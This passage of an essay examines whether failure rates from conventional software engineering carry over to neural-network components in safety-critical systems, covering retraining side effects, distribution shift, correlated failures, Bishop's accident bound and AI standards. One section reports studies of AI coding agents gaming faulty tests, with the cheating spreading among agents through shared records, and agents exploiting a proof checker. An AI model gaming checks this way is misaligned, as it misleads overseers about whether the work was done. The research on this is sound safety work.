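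However, weak spots raise the failure rate only if ordinary use reaches them, and random camera noise will rarely match a pattern that an attacker has calculated. Failures in ordinary use can also share a cause, such as the Waymo software's difficulty with stopped school buses. Retraining may then repair many weak spots at once. If developers add photographs of an unfamiliar type of vehicle to the training data, the network should get better at recognising that vehicle from other angles and in other light.

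So a few frequent causes may account for most of a network's failures too, but an engineer can't assume that these causes follow Adams's distribution. Checking this would require deciding which wrong answers share a cause. Adams could count two failures as the same fault if they came from the same defect in the code, but there is no such test for networks.

### Repairs with side effects

A reviewer can read a ten-line code change and work out which other parts of the program it might affect, but retraining can change every weight in a network. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, warns that training a model further on common cases can steer it away from rarer but still real behaviour.

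An update can therefore help one customer and harm another. Suppose retraining the support chatbot cuts its failure rate on billing disputes from 20% to 10% but raises its failure rate on simple requests from 1% to 2%. The telephone company's overall failure rate would fall from 8.6% to 5.2%, but the online shop's would rise from 1.95% to 2.4%.

Changes like this occur in practice. In Meta's study of coding agents, one newer model followed instructions better but got stuck in loops more often. Zhao cites a 2024 study of several families of language models. Training these models to follow instructions made them more often correct and less sensitive to wording, but also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give plausible wrong answers, some of which people failed to notice. A company that relied on its users to catch errors might have been worse off after this training, even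 though a count of correct answers would have shown an improvement.

Conventional repairs go wrong too. Programmers introduced almost 80% of the software defects behind recalled medical devices while changing an existing product, and the weakness in the A330's flight control software came from a fix. Developers of learned systems can also avoid retraining by adding a conventional rule outside the network, such as one that sends every question about medicine doses to a pharmacist. The difference is one of degree, but it affects how much developers must retest. With conventional code, a reviewer can sometimes show that a change doesn't affect a critical function, so evidence from the old version still applies. After retraining, developers have much less basis for that argument, so they need to test the whole network again.

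### Inputs that change

Any program can receive inputs that its developers didn't expect, but the risk is greater for neural networks because their accuracy depends on the examples they trained on. The National Academies describe three ways this dependence can cause errors. The training data may not cover all the conditions of use, they may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use. The last problem matters because training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over rare ones. For example, a model trained on images from a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans.

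Engineers can restrict a system to the conditions it was built for and add a detector for when those conditions no longer hold. A driver-assistance system designed for motorways in daylight and good weather could use satellite positioning to confirm that it is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog. But if the fog detector is a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong. Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect than fog because networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so a network may not register an object as unfamiliar if it differs from familiar ones only in other features. Developers can test the detector on objects they held back from training, but they can't check before release whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter in use.

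Conventional software has no general protection against unexpected inputs either. The A330's flight computers, for example, received a pattern of data spikes that nobody had thought to test. But a conventional program often has stated limits, such as a range of valid temperatures, and simple code can check whether an input is within them. The limits of a network that interprets camera images are much harder to state.

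### Copies that fail together

Every copy of a program has the same faults, so shared failures already occur in conventional software. But AI agents can also read each other's work and adopt faulty behavior from it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Each agent was told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to make the faulty test pass.

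Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

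Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid didn't choose which agents had cheating neighbours, so other differences, such as some problems being easier to cheat on, may explain part of that gap. His experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. For example, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

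This makes it risky to calculate a team's failure rate from its members' separate rates. In Vaid's teams, about a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. If four agents each cheated independently on a third of tasks, all four would cheat on only about 1% of tasks. But once one agent's cheat is in the record as accepted, and each of the other three has a 94% chance of cheating, all three will cheat about 83% of the time.

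A reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Cheating can also start without a planted cheater. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the software that checked their proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Some of the other agents objected but didn't stop the spread. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each one is safe alone.

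Vaid's rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because he gave them problems they couldn't pass honestly. The spread of cheating also depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold for every Claude model or every task. Warnings from the honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, and when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Developers can also keep agents from seeing each other's work until it has passed hidden tests. Engineers similarly try to keep redundant safety channels independent, so although the conventional numbers aren't useful here, the conventional approach to shared failures still is.

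### Engineered checks around a learned part

The gap between learned and conventional systems looks smaller if we compare whole systems instead of components. In many accidents with conventional software, the code correctly implemented the wrong requirements. A system may also catch a learned component's failures, as the checks in Waymo's cars are meant to do. Waymo's low crash rate is the best evidence that this can work.

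Bishop roughly estimates how much such protection can achieve. Studies suggest that separately written backup programs cut dangerous failures by a factor of 100 at most, and a person who has to step in under stress may add another factor of ten. With both, one in 1,000 dangerous failures would still cause an accident. A component that failed dangerously once in 1,000 hours would then cause one accident in a million hours. To meet the airliner target of one in a billion hours, the component could fail dangerously only once in a million hours, and showing that would take about three million hours of testing without a failure.

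Designers can also work backwards from a target for the whole system, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes. Suppose the designers of an underwater robot will tolerate one collision in 100,000 missions, and a simple sonar alarm prevents the collision 99% of the time when the robot's learned classifier misses an obstacle. The classifier can then miss an obstacle in the robot's path on up to one mission in 1,000. Showing this would take about 3,000 missions without a miss, whereas testing only the whole robot would take 300,000 missions without a collision.

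The calculation assumes that the alarm works as well on the obstacles the classifier misses as on any others. This is plausible for a conventional sonar alarm, but much less so for a second network trained on similar data, because both networks might miss the same obstacles.

### Bishop's bound for a learned system

Bishop's limit on accidents over a fleet's lifetime, N × p_acc ÷ p_fix, seems a promising way to assess learned systems because it doesn't require a very low failure rate. He suggests that it could apply to any systematic design fault that engineers can fix. For a network, N would be the number of failure regions, which are separate groups of inputs on which it fails dangerously. The next table compares his example with invented figures for a learned system.

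| | Conventional software | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults or failure regions (N) | 1 | 50 |
| Chance that a failure leads to a successful repair (p_fix) | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a failure becomes an accident (p_acc) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures over the fleet's lifetime, at most | 10 | 2,500 |
| Expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime, at most | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The limit on expected accidents is 250 times as high for the learned system, with a factor of 50 from its additional failure regions and a factor of five from the lower chance that repairs succeed. If both systems reached their limits, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1% for the conventional software and about 91% for the learned system. To bring the learned system's limit down to 0.01, its safeguards would have to let only one in 250,000 failures become an accident, while Bishop considers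 one in 1,000 realistic.

All six inputs are guesses, including Bishop's three for conventional software. The 50 regions and the 2% are illustrative. The two systems also may not have the same chance of a failure becoming an accident.

The repair rate could easily be much higher than 2%. Bishop's 10% is low mainly because in-flight failures are hard to diagnose, and he expects almost every repair to succeed once investigators know the cause. Driverless cars record their sensor data, so their developers may be able to diagnose most failures. If they diagnosed 80% of failures and half of the repairs worked, the repair rate would be 40% and the limit would fall from 2.5 accidents to 0.125.

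The bound assumes that repairs add no new faults, and the result could be much worse if they do. At a 2% repair rate, developers would need an average of 50 attempts to repair each failure region. If each attempt also had a 2% chance of creating a new region, they would create one on average for every one they repaired, and the expected number of accidents would have no limit. For Bishop's conventional software, that would happen only if the chance of adding a fault reached 10%.

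So the bound can't yet give a trustworthy number for a learned system, but it shows what developers should measure. The most useful figures would be how often a repair works and how often it breaks something else, both of which developers could collect from their own update records.

### What standards and official bodies require

None of the main standards and official documents on learned components appears to assign them a failure rate. Most call for developers to argue that their particular system is safe enough.

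The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. They recommend dividing a system's conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where a mistake could do more harm. Developers would estimate how much training data they need to reach each target, and a separate team would collect its own data to test the result.

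According to the ISO/IEC report, established functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid its use. The report sorts AI components by type of technology and by how much influence they have on the system, but it describes the risk of each combination only qualitatively. It also discusses conventional safeguards, such as a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits. ISO/IEC is working on a more formal successor in several parts. One part covers requirements, and another, which gives examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

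ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in cars. Slides by the engineering firm Critical Systems Labs quote it as saying that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk from AI. It instead sets out principles for making a safety argument for each project. A draft from August 2024 had a section on choosing metrics and thresholds, which suggests that developers are expected to justify their own figures.

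UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to write a safety case that supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. That evidence could include a measured failure rate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets objectives for managing training data, checking the trained model and assessing its safety, and the requirements depend on the level of risk. EASA says the document is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a German Aerospace Center paper, notes that regulators have not yet specified which tools and methods developers should use to meet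 such objectives.

EASA has since proposed formal specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that these will initially limit how critical an AI system can be, and will not allow safety-related systems to learn in service. Those restrictions address two of the difficulties with transferring failure rates. A frozen model stays the same as the version engineers tested, and a limit on criticality means nobody has to show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.
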